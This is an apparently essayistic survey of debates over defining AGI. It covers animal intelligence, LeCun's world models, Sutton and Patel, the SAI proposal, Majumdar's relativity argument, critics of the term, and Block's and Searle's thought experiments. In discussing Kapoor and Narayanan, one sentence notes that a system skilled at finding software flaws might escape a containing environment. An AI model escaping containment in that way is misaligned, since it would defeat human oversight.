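Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces the arithmetic LeCun used that year to support his comparison. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. LeCun asked why such systems weren't as smart as a cat, and concluded that something big was missing. But the two totals aren't really comparable. Language Log points out that a connection between neurons is much more complicated than a parameter, and that cats can't summarise the news. One reader added that much of a cat's brain is busy running its body.

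LeCun's account of what is missing is more informative. In a February 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that learn world models from their senses, have persistent memory, and can plan and reason. LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain in *Learning Abstractions* that a world model predicts what state would follow from the current state of the world and an imagined action. A cat with a world model could imagine jumping straight to a high shelf, predict that it would fall, and climb up by way of a chair instead. With persistent memory, it would still remember the next day that the chair wobbles.

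LeCun doubts that a system can learn this by predicting every detail of its input, as LLMs do. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but a video has too many possible next frames, and most of their details are unpredictable. He proposes training a system to ignore those details and predict a more abstract description of the scene. One such system, V-JEPA 2, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them elsewhere, without training in that task or data from those robots, but a cat can do far more.

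LeCun's view hadn't changed much more than two years after the original comparison. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that machines can't yet do "even what a cat can do". He now has a commercial interest in the question, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is working on "advanced machine intelligence".

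LeCun uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, whether or not it reaches human level. A machine with a cat's mind would therefore have advanced machine intelligence, but it wouldn't be human-level AI, which LeCun says must have *all* the capabilities of humans.

### Latapie's common sense

*Common Sense Is All You Need* (Latapie, 2025) argues that AI can't become truly autonomous until it has the common sense that even the simplest animals show when they find food and avoid danger. This common sense has four components: interpreting things in context, such as recognising a stop sign partly hidden by leaves; changing approach when something unexpected happens; learning by interacting with the surroundings; and starting with very little prior knowledge. The surroundings can be abstract, so on this view a program could acquire some common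 sense from ARC's grid puzzles without a body.

The requirement to start with little knowledge doesn't fit animals well. Zador and colleagues stress that animals are born with most of the skills they need or can pick them up from very little experience. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving programme, told Patel that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes. Taking animals as the standard therefore means including a good deal of built-in knowledge.

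Latapie also predicts that self-driving cars will never drive in all conditions without human help unless they acquire common sense. So far the evidence is mixed. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, and the company calculates that they have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). But Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that people in remote centres still helped the cars, though he didn't know how much. The cars may lack the common sense Latapie has in mind, but they have become safe and useful anyway, at least on the roads where they operate.

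### Whether animals have general intelligence

Using animals as the standard for general intelligence assumes that their intelligence is general. An animal's mind might instead be a collection of specialised mechanisms, each evolved to solve one problem. A species that stores food, for example, could have an excellent memory for places and an ordinary one for everything else.

Biologists have borrowed the psychologists' method of giving many individuals the same tests and looking for a general factor. The standard set for mice has five tasks, including learning to fear a signal, telling smells apart and finding the way through a maze. Mice that do well at one tend to do well at the others. Burkart and colleagues report that a single factor generally accounts for 30–40% of the variation, compared with about 40% in people. The factor also predicts how well mice do on tests of reasoning, such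 as working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item means. One study of 43 mice found that the factor didn't simply reflect fearfulness, sharper senses or better movement.

The results for primates are less consistent. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested only 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, but Burkart and colleagues count the results as evidence for a general factor. One study of 99 chimpanzees found a general factor. An earlier study of 106 did not, but it didn't find one in two-year-old children either, which suggests that the problem may have been the tests. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) covered 99 animals from seven primate species and also found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues warn that studies this small can easily miss one. There is also evidence for a general factor in birds, most recently from Flaim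 and Blaisdell (2024), *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

Poirier (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between animals' abilities and found that the average was only 0.185, which is relatively weak support for general intelligence. This seems to conflict with the figures for mice, but it may not. If five tests all correlate with one another at *r*, their main component accounts for

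(1 + 4*r*) ÷ 5

of the variation. With *r* at 0.185, that is 35%, in the middle of the range for mice. Five completely unrelated tests would give 20%. A figure of 30–40% from five tests is therefore compatible with quite weak correlations. The same figure means more in human studies, which usually include more tests. With ten tests, for example, the average correlation would have to be about 0.33 for the main component to reach 40%.

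Other researchers doubt that a general factor would show general intelligence at all. Arden and Zietsch (2017) titled their paper *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the factor describes a population and doesn't measure how general any individual is. Factor analysis detects only differences between individuals, so a thousand identical mice that could each learn almost anything would show no general factor. Mice with only specialised mechanisms might show one if some were healthier or more interested in the food than others.

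Burkart and colleagues accept that the link between the factor and general intelligence still needs testing, particularly in primates. The mouse experiments on reasoning are better evidence than the correlations because they test flexibility directly. They give some reason to think that a mouse doesn't act only on instinct, but not that it has the breadth most people mean by AGI. LeCun argues that even humans don't have general intelligence, since a $30 gadget can beat us at chess.

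### Whether evolutionary time measures difficulty

Step 3 of the evolutionary argument, that abilities which took longer to evolve are harder to build, is the easiest to attack. Karpathy also tried using evolutionary time as a guide, but he concluded that animal intelligence may not be "too tricky", because animals have been around for only a few hundred million years. Bacteria, by contrast, existed for about two billion years without producing anything much more complex, so he thinks that transition was probably hard. He also sees the cleverness of ravens, whose brains are quite unlike ours, as a slight sign that intelligence evolved more than once.

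Patel suggested in the same conversation that animal intelligence might be quite simple, because it arrived almost as soon as there was enough oxygen. He dates squirrel-level intelligence to around 600 million years ago, which is too early because mammals appeared long after that, but his general point stands. Moravec counts the time that animals spent improving their senses and movements, while Karpathy and Patel count the time before animals appeared, so they reach opposite conclusions about how simple animal intelligence is.

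The last step was also not necessarily easy just because it was quick. Animals with good eyes and limbs lived for hundreds of millions of years before one lineage developed language and began to accumulate knowledge. Karpathy would have expected evolution to get stuck on "animal-like life forms doing animal-like things". Patel mentions one explanation for the long wait, from the writer Gwern and the researcher Carl Shulman, that few species benefit from being much cleverer. A bird with a much bigger brain would be too heavy to fly, while early humans had hands and could use extra intelligence to make tools. If so, the long wait reflects what was useful to animals and isn't evidence of what is hard to build.

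Engineers also have a vast written record of human thought, which evolution lacked. Karpathy therefore says that AI companies are building "ghosts" rather than animals. lnebres's *speaking with ghosts* quotes a blog post in which he describes these ghosts as "imperfect replicas", distilled statistically from human documents. He calls training on this text "crappy evolution", because it is a practical substitute for the process that gave animals their starting abilities. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning more than it passes on knowledge, since three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks training on text gives a model both. He would still like to make the ghosts more like animals over time.

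Progress since Moravec has also supported only part of his argument. AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and have since solved open research problems, but no robot can yet do the housework. Moravec was right that things animals find easy can be very hard for machines, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. But he also believed that abstract thought was effective only because perception and movement supported it. That is not strictly true of machines, since they could prove difficult theorems before they could do the housework.

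Sutton answered this by telling Patel that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a machine has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. He also said that LLMs mimic people, who do have a model of the world, so one could argue that LLMs get their understanding from creatures with bodies. This argument supports a weaker version of Moravec's claim, in which someone had to learn about the world by moving around in it, but not necessarily the machine. In that case, animal-level ability isn't a milestone that every AI has to pass.

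### Imitation and experience

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that learning by imitation is continuous with the way a squirrel learns. When an LLM predicts the next word, it gets a better score the more probability it gave to the right word. This is like reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts for only one word. Developers then give the model longer tasks with answers they can check, such as mathematical problems and computer programs. Without the imitation stage, a model would almost never solve an olympiad problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

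People also learn by imitation. In the original interview, Patel described Arctic hunters who copy their elders to learn how to catch seals, because nobody could work out the whole procedure alone. Sutton agreed, but called imitation "a small thing on top of" trial and error.

Sutton also conceded that researchers could, in principle, start with human knowledge and add experience later. He thinks this has always gone badly in practice, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and then lose to people whose methods learn from experience on a larger scale. The history of Go partly supports both views. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, while its successor AlphaZero began from scratch and became the stronger player, as Sutton would expect. But AlphaGo was already superhuman, so starting from human examples hadn't held it back very much.

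Patel and Sutton disagree less about what LLMs lack. Patel accepts that LLMs need far more data than animals do and stop learning once they are in use, and he thinks true AGI would have to keep learning. He suspects that a fairly simple addition to an LLM might be enough, such as a way for the model to trigger its own training on what it has just seen. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to replace LLMs. Experiments could settle this disagreement about how to build AGI. If an LLM with such an addition learned a job over several months as an employee does, Sutton's objection would be much weaker.

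### A cat at the office

If LeCun's research succeeded completely and produced a machine with the mind of a cat, the machine would still fail every definition of AGI based on work. It couldn't complete any project on the Remote Labor Index, and it would do few jobs, if any, better than a person. It would also get no points for mathematics or for reading and writing in the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, and it would fall far short of Bennett's artificial scientist. It would do much better by Wang's definition, because a cat adapts all its life with limited knowledge and resources.

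Animal-level ability is therefore not enough for what most people call AGI, and none of these researchers claims that it is. It is more plausible that an AGI would need some of the abilities animals have, but not all of them. A person who is paralysed from the neck down can't leap between branches or build a dam, but is still generally intelligent. LeCun and Sutton mostly find that AI systems lack the ability to keep learning, remember and plan in an unfamiliar situation. A definition of AGI could require all of that without mentioning animals.

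## Whether the term should be replaced or dropped

LeCun would rather drop the term than define it better. On a podcast in December 2025 he said there was "no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the phrase for human intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly called him "just plain incorrect".

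Other critics reject the term for different reasons. Some think it means nothing until someone specifies the tasks, or that it presents value judgements as science. Others expect little to change when AGI arrives, or think the term mainly helps people raise money. Someone could accept any one of these objections and reject the rest.

### Human intelligence as a specialism

LeCun and three co-authors make his case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They examine two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, from abstract thinking to walking over rough ground. They reply that evolution gave us the abilities we needed to survive, and that the range looks wide only because we can't see what lies outside it.

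The second reason is that a person can specialise in almost anything, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player of all time, but it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good at it only by human standards.

Hassabis thinks LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence as Legg and Hutter defined it. A generally intelligent system could in theory *learn* anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis believes that both brains and today's AI models come close to this. He finds it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only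 a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides agree on how well Carlsen plays chess, but they disagree about whether generality should be measured by what a mind could learn in principle or by what it can learn in a lifetime. Most definitions of AGI don't depend on either measure, because they use "general" more loosely. People understand, for example, that a general hospital doesn't treat every conceivable illness. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters because it describes the goal of a whole field, and researchers who think humans are general may settle for imitating them.

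They also argue that true generality is impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, roughly, no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Suppose a program is given the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict whether the next is 0 or 1. If every sequence is equally likely, the next digit will be 1 half the time, and no method does better than tossing a coin. But in the real world some sequences are much more likely than others, so the theorem doesn't rule out a system that does well on all the problems people actually face.

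Their more practical argument is that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them on fewer tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, set a new standard by working only on that problem. They doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match it. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

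Recent results fit poorly with this view. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest reported score on the Remote Labor Index, is also one of the models that solved open problems in physics. Goldfeder and colleagues account for such cases by arguing that some broad models send each query to a specialised part of the network and so are internally specialised. That makes their claim hard to test, because they could describe any successful generalist as a team of specialists.

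### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AGI to describe something possible, to be at least as general as the name implies, and to provide a way to measure progress. They find that every well-known definition fails at least one of these tests. In their view, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition isn't really general because it stops at human abilities, and OpenAI's can't be assessed because the list of jobs to test keeps growing. They call Legg and Hutter's measure infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every environment. That last objection is unfair because the measure is a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

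The proposed replacement for AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It doesn't need to have all these skills at once. For example, a system that starts with no trades but can master any trade in a week could have SAI, whereas one that starts with a hundred trades and never learns another could not, even though an employer might prefer it.

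The proposed measure is how fast a system learns new tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this much clearer than measuring performance, which requires an endless series of benchmarks, but speed must also be measured on particular tasks. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and cooking in a month, while another takes a week to learn each, their ranking depends on how much cooking matters. It also depends on how well a system must cook to count as having learned, and on whether speed is measured in hours, examples or energy. Goldfeder and colleagues offer no test that settles these questions. They also leave "useful" undefined, saying that the choice makes little difference to their argument, although people who define AGI by work disagree about what counts as useful.

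The SAI proposal changes the name more than the underlying idea. Its proponents acknowledge that SAI is close to Chollet's definition. They differ from him mainly in refusing to call such a system general and in rejecting human intelligence as the benchmark for progress. But SAI still needs a human baseline, because determining whether a system exceeds humans requires measuring humans.

Other new names include LeCun's own "advanced machine intelligence". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses its title for a stage between narrow AI and AGI, and describes its argument as "anti-shortcut" rather than anti-AGI. New terms usually seem clearer than old ones, partly because few people have used them yet.

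### General relative to which tasks

Even if humans are general enough, "human-level" has no fixed reference group, because people differ in upbringing, schooling, culture and access to tools (Majumdar, 2026, *The Relativity of AGI*). Majumdar argues that "general" is similarly incomplete, because it means nothing until someone specifies the tasks.

Majumdar therefore defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that gives how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing and other resources. A system has to meet nine conditions, such as learning within a task, combining skills and judging its own chances of success. The condition for breadth is

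P(score on a task ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *P* is the probability for a random task from the distribution, *θ* (theta) is the pass mark, and *δ* (delta) is the largest share of tasks the system may fail.

Suppose *δ* is 10%, and an assistant passes 99% of office tasks but only 20% of household repairs. An accountancy firm and a landlord could agree on everything the assistant can do and still disagree about whether it is broad enough. If 95% of the firm's tasks are office work and the rest are repairs, the assistant would pass about 95% of them, which is enough. If the landlord has equal numbers of each, it would pass only about 60%, which isn't.

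This is a good argument for naming the tasks, but Majumdar claims to have proved much more. The theorem that generality is relative compares two distributions with one task each, one the system does well and one it does badly. Nobody would call a system general for passing a test with one question, so the theorem has little bearing on realistic mixtures of tasks. An assistant that passed 95% of office tasks and 95% of repairs would satisfy the firm, the landlord and anyone who needs a mix of the two.

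Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than *δ*, the failure rate that the definition allows. If a system may fail 10% of tasks and actually fails 5%, no change affecting less than 5% of the tasks can make it fall short on breadth. An arbitrarily small change could disqualify only a system that is already at the limit.

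Another theorem, titled "No Distribution-Independent AGI", shows only that a system's average score under the least favourable task distribution equals its score on its worst task. A system that did well on every task would therefore do well under every distribution. The proof that no system can be robust against unrestricted changes to its tasks is flawed because it works only if the definition allows no failures at all.

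Majumdar's last main result is that no system can certify itself as AGI, so plans for AI to improve itself can't rely on such certification. The argument uses Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, which implies that no program can correctly judge *every* possible program for a property of this kind. The theorem doesn't rule out judging a particular system. For example, no program can work out for every other program whether it will ever stop, but anyone can see that a program that just prints "hello" once will stop. The theorem may not apply here, since it concerns programs that could run forever, and Majumdar's systems have to work within a fixed budget.

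Many useful words are relative. A man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, but "tall" is still meaningful because the context usually makes the comparison clear, which it often doesn't for "AGI". Majumdar is right that a forecast of AGI is incomplete if it doesn't specify the tasks, but forecasters can fix this by specifying them.

### The values inside the goal

Choosing the tasks for a test of intelligence also means deciding which abilities are worth having. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes this a central objection. The paper compares intelligence to health and well-being, which carry assumptions about what is desirable. Calling someone healthy, for example, is partly saying that their condition is good. A test of intelligence likewise reflects values, even if its designers present it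 as neutral. The paper cites Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as a definition that leaves these values unexamined.

OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a contentious basis for choosing research goals. Hendrycks and colleagues gave hearing as many points as reasoning. Neither choice follows from facts about what machines can do, so more experiments wouldn't show that either was wrong.

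Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn of "generality debt", which builds up when developers call a tool general to put off deciding what it is for. An engineer can test a lift because she knows how many people it should carry. Testing a system under normal operating conditions is much harder if its makers advertise it for everything.

They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more of the people whom the technology will affect. They accept that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the problems, and credit Morris and colleagues with openly separating several disagreements. But they think people want AGI as a goal largely because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

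One reply is that a vague term can still guide research, as "health" guides medicine. Doctors may disagree about whether a contented person with a well-controlled illness is healthy, but this has not stopped them from developing vaccines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree that contested terms aren't inherently a problem. They cite an argument that disagreement about "privacy" is desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls AGI another such "essentially contested" concept, one whose users know that others dispute it. For example, when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model did but not about whether that counted as general intelligence.

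The comparison with health supports keeping the term, but it also supports the advice to set specific goals. Medical researchers usually try to lower blood pressure or cure a particular cancer rather than produce health in general, and they can tell whether they have succeeded. People also don't treat health as a milestone that a company could announce it had reached.

### Whether anyone would notice

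Companies do make such announcements about AGI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that such an announcement would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had gone off and its effects were immediate.

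AGI has no equivalent of the explosion. Ethan Mollick called OpenAI's model o3 a "jagged AGI" when it was released in 2025, and about a year and a half later he used the same term for the far more capable Fable 5.2. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, joined Greg Brockman in saying that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

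Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI's effects wouldn't be immediate, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise before a new technology makes much difference. With electricity and computing, this took decades. They also think OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world more than a property of an AI system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people. Under that definition, we could call a system AGI only in retrospect, after seeing its effect on the economy.

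They apply a similar distinction to danger. Capability, as they use the word, belongs to the system, while power depends on what people allow it to do, so a very capable AI could remain a tool under human oversight. This separation is the most questionable part of their case, because capability affects how well restrictions work. A system that is good at finding flaws in software may escape an environment that would have contained a weaker one. They accept that AI might start to improve itself without limit and want early warning of that, but point out that definitions of AGI don't track it.

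A change can also be important without having a clear date. People become adults gradually, but the difference between a child and an adult still matters, and the law sets an age of adulthood because it needs a clear cutoff. Kapoor and Narayanan have good reason to say that we learn little from a company's announcement, but that doesn't mean the change itself will be slow or minor. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in about a year, partly because of better set-ups, and businesses have reason to plan for that whatever they call it.

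### Whom the word serves

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are more hostile to the term. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call it a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. They argue that promises of AGI draw money and attention away from present problems and help the industry avoid accountability. They cite, for example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who suggested that we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also say these promises helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

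A promise like Schmidt's is hard to hold anyone to, because if AGI arrives and the climate keeps warming, he can say that it wasn't really AGI. Hanna and Bender recommend asking what social or political problems a speaker is trying to cover up.

That is sensible advice about speakers, but it doesn't settle whether the concept is good. A drug company's profit motive is a reason to check its trials, but it isn't evidence that the drug fails. The people who coined "AGI" weren't selling it, either. Gubrud was worried about war, and Goertzel's circle struggled to be taken seriously.

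Hanna and Bender's description of the technology is also out of date. They wrote that chatbots are proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Developers still start by training these models to predict words, but the models have since learned unfamiliar games and completed architectural and design projects that clients once paid professionals to do.

### Clear from far away

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a destination that is clear from afar but becomes vague as one arrives. He argued that this vagueness doesn't show that the destination was never a place.

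An earlier blog post, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, similarly compares AGI to a holiday in New York. Travellers on the other side of the world easily agree to buy tickets to New York. As they get closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, then Brooklyn or Broadway, and finally which seats in which theatre. The post concludes that people argue about whether AGI is here because it is very close. One commenter objected that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, which doesn't mean it is near. The objection counts against the post's conclusion but not against Irving's narrower claim that a real destination can look vague from close up.

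Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has a similar view of AGI but thinks it is time to move on from the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She doesn't object to fuzziness in itself, since love and justice are fuzzy too, and she says the term was useful when every AI system was far from meeting any of the definitions, because people could use it and be understood. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so the term is now misleading.

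She says the definitions have spread out because AI's progress has been jagged. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all of them at about the same time. Early researchers often pictured it that way. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A chatbot can now discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but greasing a car requires a robot. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago, but on a strict reading of OpenAI's charter it may be years away. The comparison with New York is fair only if some of the travellers were going to Manhattan and others to Buffalo, nearly 300 miles away.

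Toner suggests that people who expect AI to transform the world should name the milestone they have in mind, such as AI that does all AI research without human help, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that could keep itself running without people supplying its energy and chips. These descriptions also leave some room for argument. For example, people could dispute whether research is fully automated if a manager still approves the budget, but they would agree on which milestone they were discussing.

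## Whether behaviour is enough

Toner's milestones all describe what an AI can do. Two people could agree that a system had reached every one of them and still disagree about whether it was intelligent, if one of them also cared about how it did these things. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether two systems could behave alike in every possible test, yet one be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

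Block defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than someone else. His opponents are behaviourists, who think that being intelligent consists only of the right actual and potential behaviour.

### Turing's reason for using a test

Turing wasn't trying to define thinking, though he is sometimes taken for a behaviourist. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) starts with the question "Can machines think?" and objects that if its meaning depends on how people ordinarily use the words, it should be answered by an opinion poll, which he considers absurd. He therefore replaces the question, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a closely related one about the imitation game that is easier to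 state clearly.

Turing also argued that good conversation should satisfy us that a machine thinks. A critic, Professor Jefferson, had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, yet we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners question a student to find out whether he understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if its answers stayed good.

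Turing treated success at the imitation game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine that thinks in its own way might similarly fail to pass for a person. Block argues that success isn't sufficient either.

### Block's lookup machine

Block first makes the behaviourist position as strong as he can. In his version, conversational intelligence is the *capacity* to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. People who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still have this capacity, even though they don't show it.

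He then describes a machine that has the capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence. Its programmers choose a length for the test, such as an hour, and list every conversation that two people could type in that time with sensible replies from one side. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. It does the same after each later remark, using the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. It always has a sensible reply, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply it gives, such as a pun.

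Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so seems to be a genius. We usually judge intelligence by what people do, but we change our minds when we learn that someone was only passing on another person's thinking.

Block's psychologism doesn't require intelligent beings to work as humans do. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he would think it chauvinist to call them unintelligent because their psychology was different from ours. He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour, looking up every response, doesn't count as intelligence.

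### Why no such machine could exist

Suppose there are 20 plausible choices for each word of a 1,000-word conversation, which takes about five minutes to speak. The number of possible conversations is

20^1000 ≈ 10^1301

whereas the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block has a more economical version of the machine, which stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator contributes half the words, it needs about 20^500, or 10^650, entries, which is still hopeless. Estimates for an hour's conversation vary with the assumptions. Block discusses a figure of 10^1500, while McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, arrives at about 10^17,500.

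Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates the longest Turing test that the largest possible memorizing machine could pass. He generously assumes that the machine is as big as the universe and stores one bit in every cube about 10^−35 metres across. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information a word, each additional 0.06 seconds of conversation doubles the size of the lookup table it needs. The machine runs out of space after about 37 seconds, and a universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. It also can't fetch replies from storage faster than light, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds.

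Any real machine that can talk sensibly for an hour must therefore work out at least some of its replies. It has to compress what it knows into something much smaller than a list of answers, and generalise from that to remarks it has never met. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, builds a definition on this. A system's "intelligence density" is

log *N* ÷ *C*

where *N* is the number of independent outputs it can produce and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits and scores 0.01. A table of 10,000 products takes about 70,000 bits and scores 0.0002, so the score falls as the table grows. A procedure for multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its score keeps rising. Choi says that the table memorises while the procedure *knows*. Chollet's definition deals with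 memorisation in a similar way, by giving little credit for built-in solutions.

This is a good reason to think that nobody will ever encounter Block's machine, but it doesn't defend behaviourism, because the length of a system's description is a fact about its internal workings. Choi accepts that two systems can give identical answers over any finite range and still belong in different classes. Under this definition, a circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length doesn't count as knowing addition, while a general procedure does, even if nobody ever tests either on longer numbers. Block made the same point about an earlier proposal, which required an intelligent system to avoid an explosion in the resources it needs. He said that anyone who adds such a condition concedes that internal processing matters.

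### What the machine proves

Block's main answer to the objection about size is that his point concerns the concept of intelligence. If being intelligent *meant* being able to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine that replied sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Such a machine does not seem contradictory, even if it is physically impossible.

This argument works only if the machine would be unintelligent, which McDermott doubts. Suppose researchers write a program that thinks as Aunt Bertha does. An automatic process could then work out all its replies in advance and store them in a table, as programmers sometimes do to make software faster. The table would be an "optimized" version of an intelligent program, and McDermott sees no reason to deny that it has whatever mind the original had. One could answer that the thinking took place when the process compiled the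 table, and that the table no more thinks than a recording of a pianist plays the piano. But the table would be too large to fit in the universe, so our intuitions about it are not very strong evidence for either side.

McDermott also quotes a more practical reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world. This is compatible with Block's conclusion, because behaviour could be good evidence of intelligence without being the same thing, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection without being the infection.

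Researchers can investigate whether actual LLMs work by lookup. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys experiments on their behaviour and inner workings, and concludes that they are, broadly, more than approximate lookup tables.

### Searle's Chinese room

Block allows that a machine with richer processing could be intelligent, but Searle argues in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program, however sophisticated, is never enough for understanding.

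Searle's main example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but people can infer that he didn't, and the program could give the same answer. Searle imagines doing the program's job himself in Chinese, which he can't read. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to send out in response to others, based only on their shapes. People outside think of the symbols as stories, questions and answers, and find his answers as good as a native speaker's. But Searle doesn't understand a word, or even know that the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the program does nothing that he isn't doing, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story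 either.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that he now contains a second system, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle finds this absurd, because that system would know only which squiggle follows which. But the dispute is about whether following the right rules could amount to more than this.

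Hector Levesque argues that Searle's answer fails. He imagines a room with a simpler task, which he says nobody could do without the appropriate mental qualities. This is plausible for addition, because someone who has memorised a procedure for adding any list of numbers has learned to add, even if the digits are unfamiliar. It is less clear that someone who has memorised a procedure for using the word "hamburger" understands it, because the word refers to something outside the room.

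Supporters of the robot reply try to supply that connection by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle answers that some of his symbols would then come from the camera and others would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would just have more symbols to shuffle. He admits that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would naturally assume it had a mind, until we learned that a program explained its behaviour.

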